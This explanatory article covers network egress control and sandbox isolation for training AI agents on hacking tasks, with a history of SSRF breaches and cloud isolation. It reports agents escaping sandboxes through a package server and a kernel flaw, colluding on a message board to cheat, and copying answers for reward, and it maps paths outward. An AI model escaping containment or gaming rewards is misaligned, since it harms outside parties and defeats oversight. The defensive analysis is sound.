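# Network egress control for training AI agents on offensive security tasks

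## How a training run on hacking tasks uses the network

Network egress control determines what traffic may leave a computing environment and where it may go. Most organisations use it to stop intruders from sending stolen data out. AI labs also use it to contain the cyber-capable agents that they train and test on hacking tasks inside their own computing clusters. A cyber-capable agent is an AI model with tools that can find and exploit security flaws with little or no human help. It should attack only the machine that the exercise provides, not the lab's other systems or the internet. Containment failed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got out through an internal package server and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

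Before releasing a model, labs test its hacking skill to learn how much damage it could do. They train for this skill partly because it also helps defenders find and fix flaws, and partly because hacking tasks suit the training method.

The training method is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program (the grader) scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model doesn't need to see a correct solution, but the score must be automatic, accurate and easy to compute. Many security tasks can be scored this way. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, and the grader only has to compare the agent's answer with it. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes training a small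 model to gain administrator rights on Linux machines, with a grader that checks whether it gained them.

The practice is recent. In August 2025, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reported training on 486 recorded attempts and listed reinforcement learning as future work. By October 2026, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, described using reinforcement learning to train a general-purpose model, with security making up 4% of the tasks. Xiaomi's agent receives the source code and compiled program of a real project and must build an input that triggers a specific known bug. Large C and C++ projects can crash in dozens of ways, so a grader that accepted any crash would reward the agent for triggering other bugs. Xiaomi's grader accepts a crash only if the type of error and the function where it occurs both match the original bug report.

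A run is one attempt by an agent at one task; reinforcement learning researchers call it a rollout. Xiaomi puts 1,568 tasks into each training step and attempts each one 16 times, which makes about 25,000 runs per update of the weights. Every run needs its own sandbox, the isolated computer that executes the agent's commands. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that a single job at the Chinese lab DeepSeek may request 32,000 sandboxes, and that one unit of the lab's platform has held over 380,000 at once. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted 3.1 million sandboxes at Amazon in two weeks.

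Most of these sandboxes sit idle while the model works out its next command, so labs pack them tightly. One DeepSeek server can hold 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. A container is a walled-off set of processes that shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which makes it harder to break out of but takes more computing resources. Cloud providers face a similar problem in tenant isolation, which means separating customers who share hardware, but here the lab already knows that some of the tenants are attackers. DeepSeek recommends microVMs for security tasks. Amazon's service, which Yan and colleagues tested mainly on software engineering, uses containers with a shared kernel, and they do not claim that it would stop a malicious neighbour.

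### One run from start to finish

*ProRL Agent* (2026) divides a run into three phases: starting the container, letting the agent work, and grading. The best-documented hacking example is *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the Linux kernel.

The control plane goes first. These are the systems that create and configure machines, networks and permissions, as opposed to those that carry the workload. It picks a server, loads a disk image with the task's software and starts the sandbox. In ExploitGym the agent finds source code there, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. A separate target machine runs the vulnerable program and holds a freshly generated flag, which the agent can reach only by executing code it has no right to execute. A controller resets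 the target whenever the agent asks. (Some tests replace the single target with a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or measuring attacks.)

The agent then works in a loop. A model server, a machine with graphics processors (GPUs) that holds the model's weights, receives the task and produces a command. The harness, a program that passes messages between the model and its tools, runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model produces the next command. GPT-5.5 averaged 375 model calls and 70 minutes per task, with a limit of two hours. During that time, an agent may install software, look up machine names, write files and attack the target repeatedly.

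When the agent submits a flag, the grader checks it. In ExploitGym, a second AI model also reads the whole record of the run to judge whether the agent used the intended flaw. Amazon grades in a separate sandbox so that nothing the agent left running can interfere. The trainer then deletes the sandboxes and passes the reward to the learner, which updates the weights. The learner pushes the new weights to the model servers for the next runs, as *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes.

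Amazon keeps the harness outside the sandbox and connects to the sandbox from there, so the sandbox never has to contact the model server. *LEGO-RL* puts the harness inside, so every model call has to leave the sandbox, where the agent has most control.

### Where each connection leads

The list below covers the connections that a run commonly makes. Not every run needs all of them.

| Connection | What it carries | Could it lead outward? |
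|---|---|---|
| Model server | Task text and tool output one way, commands the other | Rarely to the internet, but it points at the machines that hold the weights |
| Target machine | The attack | Yes, if the target has a route of its own, because an agent that takes over the target inherits it |
| Package server | Software the agent installs | Yes; many such servers fetch from public registries on request |
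| Name lookup | Questions about which address belongs to a name | Yes, if the lookup server forwards questions about outside names, since a question can itself carry data |
| Storage | Disk images, task files, results | Yes, if outsiders can also reach the store; otherwise it may lead sideways, to other runs |
| Logging | Commands, output, the record of the run | Yes, if an outside company hosts the logs; they may also contain answers |
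| Grader | The agent's answer and files | Yes, if the grader has wider network rights than the sandbox |
| Control plane and metadata service | Configuration and temporary credentials | Yes; cloud credentials can open other services and sometimes change the network rules |
| Web proxy, for tasks that need browsing | Web requests | Yes, by design |

A package server is usually an artifact store, an internal machine that holds or fetches software packages and container images so that sandboxes don't have to contact public registries. A forward proxy makes web requests for its clients and can refuse, change or record them. The metadata service is an address inside a cloud machine that gives the machine its configuration and temporary credentials. Any program on the machine, including the agent's, may be able to query it.

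Wang and colleagues put a proxy between the ExploitGym agents and everything outside. The proxy used default deny, blocking all traffic except what was on an allowlist, which covered Ubuntu and Python packages and the tools for building the browser engine. This arrangement is sensible and common, but an allowlist controls only which machines the agent can reach, not what those machines then do on the agent's behalf.

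An agent may be able to reach a forbidden destination through a permitted service that can itself reach it, a problem engineers call transitive access. Sometimes this requires a flaw in the service, such as server-side request forgery (SSRF), which lets an outsider make a trusted server send requests of the outsider's choosing. The flaw may be a zero-day, one that the vendor did not know about when somebody first exploited it. But often the service is working as intended. Huang and colleagues caught agents scanning for reachable package mirrors and using one for the Go programming language to download code from the public site GitHub.

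The lab's own shared services deserve the same suspicion. Amazon's sandboxes depend on the cluster's name lookup, control plane and internal network, which the same team also runs for other workloads. DeepSeek puts its GPU servers and its sandboxes on separate networks with a single gateway between them, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a similar hub. Incoming traffic is also a risk. In a live check, Yan and colleagues found that an unrelated workload could run commands inside sandboxes whose outgoing traffic they had already blocked. If one of those sandboxes had been used for grading, the workload could have changed the reward.

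### The threat model

A threat model states who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what needs protecting. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, deals mostly with people who misuse a model. For a training cluster, the attacker is the model itself, which starts with a legitimate place inside the network and often has administrator rights within its sandbox. The lab has also given it tools, hours to work and thousands of parallel attempts.

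Separate sandboxes do not guarantee that agents work independently. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes at OpenAI used one unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. It seems safer to plan for agents that coordinate as a single attacker than for a thousand beginners working alone.

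An agent can do damage without hostile intent, and a containment plan that relied on signs of such intent would have missed the following cases at Anthropic and DeepSeek. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude, working on capture-the-flag tasks, got into the production systems of real organisations. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, the prompt wrongly stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. When Claude came upon real systems, "it treated them as part of the exercise" (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). During an exploitation task at DeepSeek, an agent's attack commands ran by mistake in its own container instead of on the target, and crashed the underlying kernel.

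The first priority is to protect outside parties, because they never agreed to take part and may not know that the exercise exists. The second is to protect the lab's own systems, especially the model weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards.

Network access also affects whether the result is valid. If an agent can download the answer, its score no longer measures skill. Xiaomi isolates the containers for its ordinary coding tasks for this reason, after seeing agents fetch the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. Blocking the network does not guarantee validity, though. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lists cheats that need no connection, such as deleting the tests that fail. And some unintended successes are real hacking. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in ExploitGym, but only 120 of them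 through the flaw that the task was about.

### Why training differs from a single evaluation

An evaluation makes nearly the same connections as training, but the risk is quite different. Huang and colleagues describe the two as following a similar path, except that an evaluation uses the record of each run to measure the model, while training uses it to change the model.

The chance of an escape grows with the number of runs. If one run in 10,000 happened to find a way out, a single pass through ExploitGym's 898 tasks would have about a 9% chance of at least one escape. If security tasks filled 4% of each batch, training at Xiaomi's scale would involve about 1,000 security runs per step, and the chance over thirty steps would be about 95%. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that runs are independent and that the rate stays fixed. The chance would be higher if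 agents shared discoveries or learned from earlier successes.

Training also runs unfinished models. A model partway through training has not had all of its safety training, and the lab may never intend to release it. Anthropic's later alignment assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Training differs from evaluation only in degree here, since evaluators often remove safeguards on purpose to see what a model can do. The safeguards seem to matter. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task by more than a factor of 100.

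Shared services are harder to avoid in training because one batch mixes many kinds of tasks. A coding task needs packages, a research task may need the web, and a hacking task should have as little network access as possible. OpenAI used the same container platform for training and evaluation, with rules that varied by workload. If those workloads share a package server, the hacking agent can attack a service meant mainly for other tasks.

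The largest difference is reinforcement itself. Xiaomi and Amazon both use a method, group relative policy optimization, that compares attempts at the same task. In its simplest form each attempt receives an advantage

A = R − R̄,

where R is its reward and R̄ is the average reward of its group. A positive advantage makes the agent's actions more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Take a group of 16 in which honest attempts all fail and one attempt gets the answer through a hole in the network. The average is 1/16, so the bypass receives an advantage of 15/16, while each failure receives −1/16. Had eight attempts succeeded honestly, each would have received only 1/2. Xiaomi also discards groups in which every attempt fails, since they offer nothing to compare. An impossible task therefore teaches the model nothing until somebody cheats on it, and then it teaches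 cheating.

Impossible tasks are not rare. OpenAI says that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks remain unsolved by every model it has tried, and that it struggles to ensure that every problem has an intended solution at the scale of its training. In one of its training runs, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied that into its answer and earned the reward, which strengthened the behaviour. In many of the training environments of May and June 2026, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, but agents found ways to get both. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model chiefly responsible for the July incident and found that probing of infrastructure outside the task had become more common as training went on.

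A lab can withhold the reward from runs that cheat. On its coding tasks, Xiaomi sets the reward for confirmed cheating to zero before it computes the advantages. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of runs throughout. In a batch of 25,000 runs, that could still be several hundred per step, and the figure excludes any cheating the auditors missed.

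## What breaches through server-side request forgery revealed

Transitive access troubled cloud customers for years before AI labs had to deal with it. The best-documented cases involve server-side request forgery (SSRF).

Many web applications fetch content from URLs that their users supply, such as a link to preview in a chat or a photo to import. The company's server makes these requests, so they come from the server's IP address and pass any firewall that admits the server. If the application doesn't check where a URL leads, a user can supply one that points inside the company's network. The server then fetches a page that the user couldn't have opened directly, and may return its contents.

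The firewall works as configured. Its rule covers the server, and nothing in the traffic shows that someone else chose the destination. The user in effect gains whatever network access the server has.

The damage depends on what the server can reach and how much of the request the attacker controls. Some flaws let the attacker set only the address, while others also let the attacker set the headers, the labelled lines of information that accompany a web request. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) reports in *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* that it found many flaws that give control of the headers. That finding later shaped how AWS repaired its metadata service.

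### From a forged request to stolen credentials

Programs in the cloud often need credentials, for example to read a storage folder or write to a database. A metadata service lets them request temporary credentials, which AWS replaces frequently, so developers don't have to put keys in their code or copy them to each machine, where they tend to leak. The temporary credentials carry the permissions of a role, a named set of rights that the customer attaches to the machine.

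Only software on the machine can reach the metadata service. The first version of AWS's service had no other check, so any program that could send an ordinary web request from the machine could get the credentials. An SSRF flaw gets past this check because the forged request does come from the machine.

Leaking credentials is also worse than leaking a single internal page. Cloud providers put their management interfaces on the internet by design, so a thief can use stolen credentials from anywhere, as Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) points out. (Datadog sells monitoring software and publishes yearly figures on how its customers configure their clouds.) One vulnerable web application can therefore expose everything the machine's role can access.

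### Capital One, 2019

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former engineer on AWS's storage service, copied personal data held by Capital One on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Capital One, an American bank, had moved much of its computing to AWS. The public record is unusually full because the case went to trial and a regulator also took action.

The fullest account of the method is in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), a Ninth Circuit appeals ruling on Thompson's sentence. Thompson, who had left Amazon more than two years before, wrote a script that scanned millions of AWS customers' public addresses for vulnerable systems, and she used anonymising networks to hide her identity while it ran. When the script found a vulnerable system, she queried it for credentials, saved them on her own computer and used them to log in to the customer's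 cloud account.

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle Tech Worker Indicted on Federal Charges for Wire Fraud* (2019) describes the flaw as a firewall that let outside commands through to the servers behind it. At Capital One it seems to have been a web application firewall, which filters requests to a website. Cayosoft's *FBI charges former AWS engineer in Capital One breach* quotes the FBI's complaint, which describes credentials for an account whose name ended in "WAF-Role", and WAF is the usual abbreviation for such a firewall. The server that carried out the outsider's commands therefore seems to have been a security device connected to both the internet and the bank's systems.

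The next failure was that the role had more access than a firewall seems to need, including to credit card applications. It could open folders in the bank's cloud storage, and a file that Thompson left on GitHub listed more than 700 of them, according to CRN's *10 Things To Know About The Ex-AWS Worker*.

Most of the stolen data, including names, addresses, dates of birth and self-reported income, came from people and small businesses that had applied for a card between 2005 and early 2019. Capital One also lists credit scores, balances, about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. In January 2021, a year and a half after discovering the theft, the bank found another 4,700 Social Security numbers in the stolen files.

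Capital One was one of at least 30 organisations whose data Thompson took, and she took credentials from at least 200. She also used stolen credentials to create new servers in victims' accounts, mined cryptocurrency on them at the victims' expense and deleted the evidence from their logs. For an AI lab, the new servers may matter more than the stolen data. Someone with credentials to create machines can create one with its own route to the internet, and a firewall rule on the original sandbox won't apply to it.

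#### Discovery and penalties

The theft took place on 22 and 23 March. The bank learned of it nearly four months later, on 17 July, when an outside researcher wrote to its address for reporting security flaws. The Ninth Circuit identifies the researcher as Kat Valentine, a security professional to whom Thompson had sent links to the data and threats to distribute it. In 2019, prosecutors credited an unnamed GitHub user, who was probably the same person. The bank confirmed the intrusion on 19 July, and the FBI searched Thompson's home on 29 July.

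The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) doesn't mention the theft. It found that Capital One had moved to the cloud without first assessing the risks properly, and with weak network controls, weak protection against data loss and poor handling of alerts. It also found that internal auditors missed many of the gaps, and that the board failed to hold managers to account over some that the auditors raised. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. The Federal Reserve issued a parallel order giving the board 90 days to submit a plan for improvement, as CIO Dive reported. Customers' lawsuits cost the bank a further $190 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* (2022).

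A jury convicted Thompson in June 2022 of wire fraud and six counts of computer fraud and abuse. The judge sentenced her to time served, about 100 days, and five years of probation, and ordered her to pay more than $40 million in restitution. The appeals court threw out the sentence in March 2025 as unreasonably light. CyberScoop reported that the judge then imposed a similar sentence, with five years of supervised release, including three in home confinement.

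#### Whose control failed?

AWS and its critics disagreed about the cause. In a letter reproduced in *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that it "knew, or should have known" about the danger of SSRF. The senators noted that Google had built protection into its cloud in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, and that a researcher had publicly demonstrated the attack on AWS in 2014.

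AWS's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, had already told Wyden that SSRF "was not the primary factor". In a letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, Schmidt blamed the bank's misconfigured firewall and permissions that were "likely broader than intended". AWS believed that the attacker had used SSRF, but that it was one of several methods that would have worked once the attacker was through the firewall.

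Whether AWS was right depends on what the firewall allowed. If Thompson could run her own programs on the server, no check in the metadata service would have helped much, because her programs would have looked like the customer's. If she could only relay web requests through the server, a stricter version of the service would probably have stopped her. The word "commands" in the complaint could mean either. However, AWS released a stricter version before the end of 2019, and its announcement lists misconfigured web application firewalls first among the problems the new version addresses, which suggests that she was relaying requests.

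Whichever factor was primary, the bank had other chances to prevent the loss. A role without access to the storage folders would have made the credentials nearly useless for stealing data, and a storage policy that refused requests from unknown networks would have blocked Thompson's computer even with valid credentials.

### Later attacks

The same technique worked again in 2021. In February, researchers disclosed an SSRF flaw in Adminer, a tool for managing databases through a web browser, and published code that demonstrated it. By June, a group that Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, calls UNC2903 was using the flaw to steal AWS keys and then data. A machine that runs Adminer has a network position and an AWS role like any other, though few people would think of the tool as a gateway between networks.

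BeyondMachines' *Hacking campaign targets Amazon EC2 instance metadata via SSRF* (2025) reports that researchers at the security company F5 found a campaign that probed websites hosted on AWS for SSRF flaws between 13 and 25 March 2025. The attackers tried to collect credentials from version 1, the old metadata service. AWS had released the fix more than five years earlier, but the attackers presumably expected to find plenty of customers who had not switched.

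A case from April 2026 involved software closer to what a training cluster might run. LMDeploy, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is open-source software for running language models, so a training run could use it as the model server. Its image feature downloaded pictures from supplied web addresses without checking whether those addresses were internal. Anyone able to contact the server could exploit this flaw, without logging in, to reach internal systems or a metadata service. According to BeyondMachines, attacks began within 13 hours of the flaw's disclosure.

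A server-side request forgery flaw is especially serious in a model server, which holds the weights and may sit on a better-connected network than the sandboxes. The risk is greater when the harness runs inside the sandbox, as in *LEGO-RL*, because the agent may then be able to write its own requests to the model server.

AI has also made all kinds of flaws easier to find. The median cloud service in Datadog's data had 4 known high-severity or critical vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 16 in November. Datadog links this rise to the release of models that are good at security work. It also reports that autonomous agents have combined exposed metadata, over-broad credentials and long-lived secrets in intrusions lasting several days. A lab should assume that the agents it trains on hacking tasks know about metadata services.

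### How AWS repaired the metadata service

Version 2 requires steps that a caller usually can't complete through a relayed request. The caller first sends a PUT request, a type normally used for uploading, and receives a secret token. It must then include the token in a header each time it asks for metadata or credentials. A token lasts up to six hours and works only on the machine that obtained it.

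AWS chose PUT after examining other companies' web application firewalls and finding that most would not forward PUT requests. Version 2 also refuses to issue a token if the request has the header that proxies commonly add to traffic they forward.

The last protection is the hop limit. Every packet carries a counter, often starting at 64, that each device lowers by one when it forwards the packet. A device that lowers the counter to zero discards the packet. Version 2 sends the token in a packet with the counter at 1, so the packet can reach programs on the machine itself, but a machine misconfigured as a router will discard it instead of forwarding it.

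| Protection | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Opening PUT request | SSRF flaws that give control of the address only; most misconfigured firewalls | Flaws that also let the attacker choose the type of request |
| Token in a header | Attackers who can't read the first reply or can't set headers | A program on the machine, which can ask for its own token |
| Refusal of forwarded requests | Reverse proxies that label what they forward | Proxies that add no label |
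| Hop limit of 1 | Replies passing through a machine that acts as a router | Anything running on the machine itself; machines whose owner has raised the limit |

Google and Microsoft use a simpler test, requiring a fixed header in every metadata request. This stops an attacker who controls only the address, but one who can also set headers can add the required one, since its value is public and never changes. AWS argues that its own combination is always stronger than a fixed header and protects against "the vast majority" of SSRF flaws. AWS had a commercial interest in the comparison and published no counts, but its reasoning is sound, because the attacker must be able to control the request type and read a reply as well as set a header.

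Default settings mattered as well as design. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) notes that Google and Microsoft enforce their checks by default. AWS, by contrast, left version 1 running beside version 2 and asked customers to turn version 1 off. It even called version 1 "fully secure" when it announced version 2. A weaker check that applies to every machine can prevent more thefts than a stronger one that few customers enforce.

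### Adoption

Few customers enforced version 2 at first. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) found that 93% of AWS virtual machines still accepted version 1 three years after the fix. The share that accepted only version 2 rose to 21% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, according to Datadog Security Labs. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) gives the latest figure, about half, which Datadog's 2026 edition doesn't update. All these numbers come from Datadog's customers, who may well be more careful than average.

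A machine that uses version 2 of the metadata service is still exposed if it also accepts version 1, because the attacker chooses which version to query. In 2024, 70% of machines had used only version 2 for the previous two weeks, but only 32% enforced it. The owners of at least 38% of machines could therefore probably have turned off version 1 without breaking anything, but had not.

Changes to the defaults have helped more than advice. In late 2023 AWS announced that new types of virtual machine would support only version 2 unless the customer turned version 1 back on, InfoQ (2023) reported. Customers can also require version 2 across a whole account. New machines that allow version 1 then fail to launch, but existing ones keep running, according to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*. Older machines have therefore lagged, with 10% of those more than a year old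 enforcing version 2 in 2024, compared with 42% of those less than two weeks old.

This pattern is a problem for a training cluster. A lab constantly replaces its sandboxes, so they pick up new defaults quickly. The package server, proxy and logging hosts may run for years and keep their old defaults, and an agent can get these machines to make requests on its behalf. A lab that checks only its sandbox template could miss them.

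### Consequences for a sandboxed agent

AWS designed version 2 of its metadata service to stop outsiders who relay requests through a machine. An agent in a sandbox runs its own programs, so if it can reach the service, it can request a token directly. Containers don't necessarily prevent this. Datadog warned in 2024 that on AWS's and Google's managed container platforms, one compromised group of containers could by default take the host machine's credentials. The Shai-Hulud malware family, which spreads through software packages, collects credentials from the metadata service of machines it infects.

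The lab therefore has to block the metadata address on the sandbox's own host or switch the metadata service off, which AWS permits. It also makes sense to give the host a role with almost no permissions, in case the block fails. Over-broad roles are common. In Datadog's 2024 sample, 17.6% of AWS virtual machines had excessive access to data, such as the right to read every storage folder in the account.

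Some companies limit the harm from stolen credentials with a data perimeter, a set of policies that accept credentials only from expected networks or accounts. In 2026, 55% of the organisations Datadog studied had some form of data perimeter on AWS, up from 40% a year earlier. Most apply it to individual storage folders, and only 2.3% use the policies that cover a whole organisation. A perimeter would have seriously hindered Thompson, who worked from outside through anonymising networks. It is much less effective against an agent that is already on the lab's network, or that gets a server there to use the credentials for it.

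The permitted servers need separate attention because the agent can attack the package server or the proxy as an outsider would attack a website. It can't run programs there, but it can send requests that the server may act on. Version 2 makes these machines' credentials harder to steal through a relayed request, but it doesn't limit what else the server can reach. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI used SSRF against a package server to reach the internet.

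A firewall rule on the sandbox can't prevent server-side request forgery, because the forbidden connection starts at the server. To find out what an agent might reach, an administrator has to list the servers that the sandbox may contact, add everything that those servers may contact, and repeat until the list stops growing. A destination comes off the list only if another control blocks the path, such as a limit on the server's outgoing traffic or a login that the server can't complete on the agent's behalf. The server's logs also have to record which sandbox made each request, because the traffic appears to come from the server and an investigator couldn't identify the agent from the destination's records alone.

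## How cloud providers keep customers apart

AI labs can borrow cloud providers' designs for isolating tenants and learn from the providers' failures. In most of the best-known breaches between cloud customers, the attackers went through a service that the customers shared rather than breaking out of a virtual machine.

### The hypervisor and the hardware under it

A hypervisor is software that divides one physical machine (the host) into several virtual machines (the guests), each with its own kernel. Traditionally it works alongside a full operating system that handles the network, the disks and the administrators' logins, all of which an attacker can target.

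AWS's Nitro System runs networking and storage on Nitro Cards, small separate computers in the same enclosure as the main board, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. The main board runs only the customers' programs and a minimal hypervisor, which has no networking software, general-purpose file system or shell. According to AWS (2024), every type of virtual machine it has launched since the start of 2018 uses the Nitro System.

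An attacker in a guest would have to break the hypervisor and then a card to reach the provider's network. Breaking only the hypervisor would leave the attacker on a board with no network connection of its own, and the cards reject unexpected requests and raise an alarm. The other guests on the board would be in more danger than the network, because the hypervisor divides the board's memory among them.

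Some customers rent a whole machine with no hypervisor. A security chip on the main board stops them from altering the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. The chip also keeps the processors off at startup until a card has checked that firmware. Without these protections, one customer could leave malicious code behind for the next, and an agent with administrator rights could do the same on a server that a lab reuses.

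AWS reports that virtual machines run almost as fast as they would on bare hardware. The expense is in designing the chips, so a lab can rent this protection but could hardly build it for its own data centre.

#### A hypervisor with a proof

In December 2025 AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component that sits beneath the hypervisor and controls access to guests' memory. The hypervisor has to go through the engine to reach that memory, so a hypervisor bug should no longer be enough to expose a guest. AWS kept the engine small so that it could prove mathematically that it works. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, an announcement to researchers, Mulligan (2025) reports about 260,000 lines of computer-checked models and proofs.

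Two of the proved properties matter most here. Confidentiality means that if two copies of the system differ only in one guest's private data, the other guests can observe no difference between them, apart from information that the first guest is allowed to release. Integrity means that an operation that changes one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other one unchanged. Unlike testing, which can try only some sequences of events, a proof covers every sequence within its scope.

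The proofs cover less than the first announcement suggested. Mulligan described proofs for all of the engine's operations. When customers could first use the engine, Saidi wrote in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs so far covered only the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The proofs also assume that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. AWS planned to let third parties inspect the code and proofs but had not yet done so. The engine runs only on servers with AWS's own Graviton5 processors, so few AI labs can rely on it for all their sandboxes.

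### Leaks through a shared processor

Guests can leak information to each other through side channels even if the hypervisor has no bugs. A side channel reveals a secret through an indirect effect such as timing. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that compares a password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A guess that begins correctly takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker can work out the password character by character. Processors have similar leaks, often through caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data.

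AWS gives most virtual machines their own processor cores for as long as they run, which also keeps the caches inside each core private. Some sizes still share the larger L3 cache. On the cheaper burstable types, two customers may take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears what the first left behind before the second starts. Customers can also pay for a physical machine that no other customer uses.

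Reserving cores for a training sandbox leaves them idle most of the time, because the sandbox is mostly waiting for the model. AWS's rule would also require at least 800 cores for the 800 microVMs DeepSeek runs on each server, more than an ordinary server has. Labs that run this many sandboxes on one server therefore have to accept some leakage between them.

A microVM doesn't remove the problem. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) used changes in a processor's speed to identify software running inside Firecracker, AWS's microVM system. Attacks in 2025 were much more serious because they read memory. ETH Zurich researchers disclosed VMScape, which on many AMD and some older Intel processors let a guest read data from the host program that manages it. A group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam combined two processor flaws known since 2018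 to read a secret from another virtual machine on Google's cloud. They obtained no guest data on AWS, which keeps customers' memory out of its hypervisor's address space.

A lab's main precaution is to keep secrets off machines that run sandboxes. Leakage between two sandboxes might give agents a slow way to pass messages or steal a flag, but leakage from a program that holds cloud credentials could defeat the containment entirely.

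### Containers, microVMs and gVisor

Programs use system calls to request services from the kernel, such as opening a file or a network connection. In an ordinary container, those calls go straight to the host's kernel, so an agent that finds a flaw in that kernel can take over the host and every container on it. OpenAI reports that on 19 July 2026, agents at the company used a recently published Linux flaw to get out of a container and gain administrator rights on the host.

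Firecracker gives each workload its own kernel inside a microVM. An agent often has administrator rights inside the microVM from the start, but to reach the host it must still find a flaw in the Firecracker program or in the part of the host's kernel that supports virtual machines. AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology* presents it as a tool for short-lived workloads, and AWS uses it in its Lambda and Fargate services. AWS designed Firecracker to emulate very few hardware devices, because each emulated device adds code that an attacker could exploit. A filter also limits which system calls Firecracker can make, in case an attacker takes it over.

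gVisor, from Google, takes a different approach. A program called the Sentry reimplements much of the Linux kernel as an ordinary program, outside the host's kernel. It answers most system calls itself, so an attacker has to compromise the Sentry first and then attack the real kernel through the few calls that the Sentry can make.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that run untrusted code, each with its default settings, on one server. It assumes an operator that trusts its own infrastructure but not the code, which is close to a lab's situation. It leaves out side channels and attacks on the control plane. The table gives the flaws disclosed in each product's underlying engine in the two years to 20 May 2026.

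| Engine | Type | Disclosed flaws | Flaws that might let code reach the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Ordinary container | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | Kernel in user space | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun | MicroVM | 0 | 0 |

These counts are too small to rank the engines. libkrun's zero is the least reassuring count, because its developers run no public fuzzing (automated testing with malformed input) and possibly nobody has looked hard for flaws. The counts leave out the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 disclosed flaws over the same period. A container exposes its host to any of these flaws that an ordinary program can trigger. In a microVM, exploiting a kernel flaw usually gives the agent control of only its own guest. gVisor prevents the agent from reaching most kernel flaws.

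Firecracker's two flaws are still reason for caution. Andronchik and Lokhmakov had recorded no published escape from it before 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a memory error that might let a user with administrator rights in the guest run code on the host. Needing those rights would be an obstacle in most software, but an agent in a hacking sandbox may have them from its first command. The other flaw could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Nobody has published a complete takeover that uses either flaw.

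#### Slow updates

Firecracker's developers published fixes on the day they disclosed the flaws. Products that use Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor were sometimes far slower to adopt fixes. The self-hosted version of E2B's software had kept the same default Firecracker build for 399 days, so it still lacked the fix for CVE-2026-5747 more than six weeks after the fix was released. Arrakis, another product, hadn't updated Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days and had missed twelve releases, including fixes for two serious flaws.

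gVisor has the opposite problem. Its developers usually fix a flaw quietly and disclose it later. For four recent flaws, the fix came out between 165 and 458 days before the disclosure. Operators who always install the latest version were safe early. Those who update only when they see a warning were exposed for months, while anybody who read the public code changes could have worked out the flaw. A cyber-capable agent might have learned of such a flaw from its training data.

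Settings can also undo an engine's protection. Daytona, a container product, started every sandbox in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off Docker's usual filter on system calls. Operators couldn't restore the filter without changing Daytona's code. A lab should therefore test the product it has installed rather than assume that the engine's protections are in place.

#### Speed and compatibility

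According to AWS, Firecracker starts a program in as little as 125 milliseconds and adds as little as 5 MiB of memory per microVM. Each microVM also needs memory for its own kernel and for the task. In practice, DeepSeek fits only a quarter as many microVMs as containers on a server. *What Is a Firecracker microVM?*, from the hosting company Fly.io, explains that Firecracker supports only Linux guests and few devices, so tasks that attack Windows need a heavier kind of virtual machine. To run Firecracker on rented servers, a lab needs whole physical machines or a provider that allows one virtual machine inside another.

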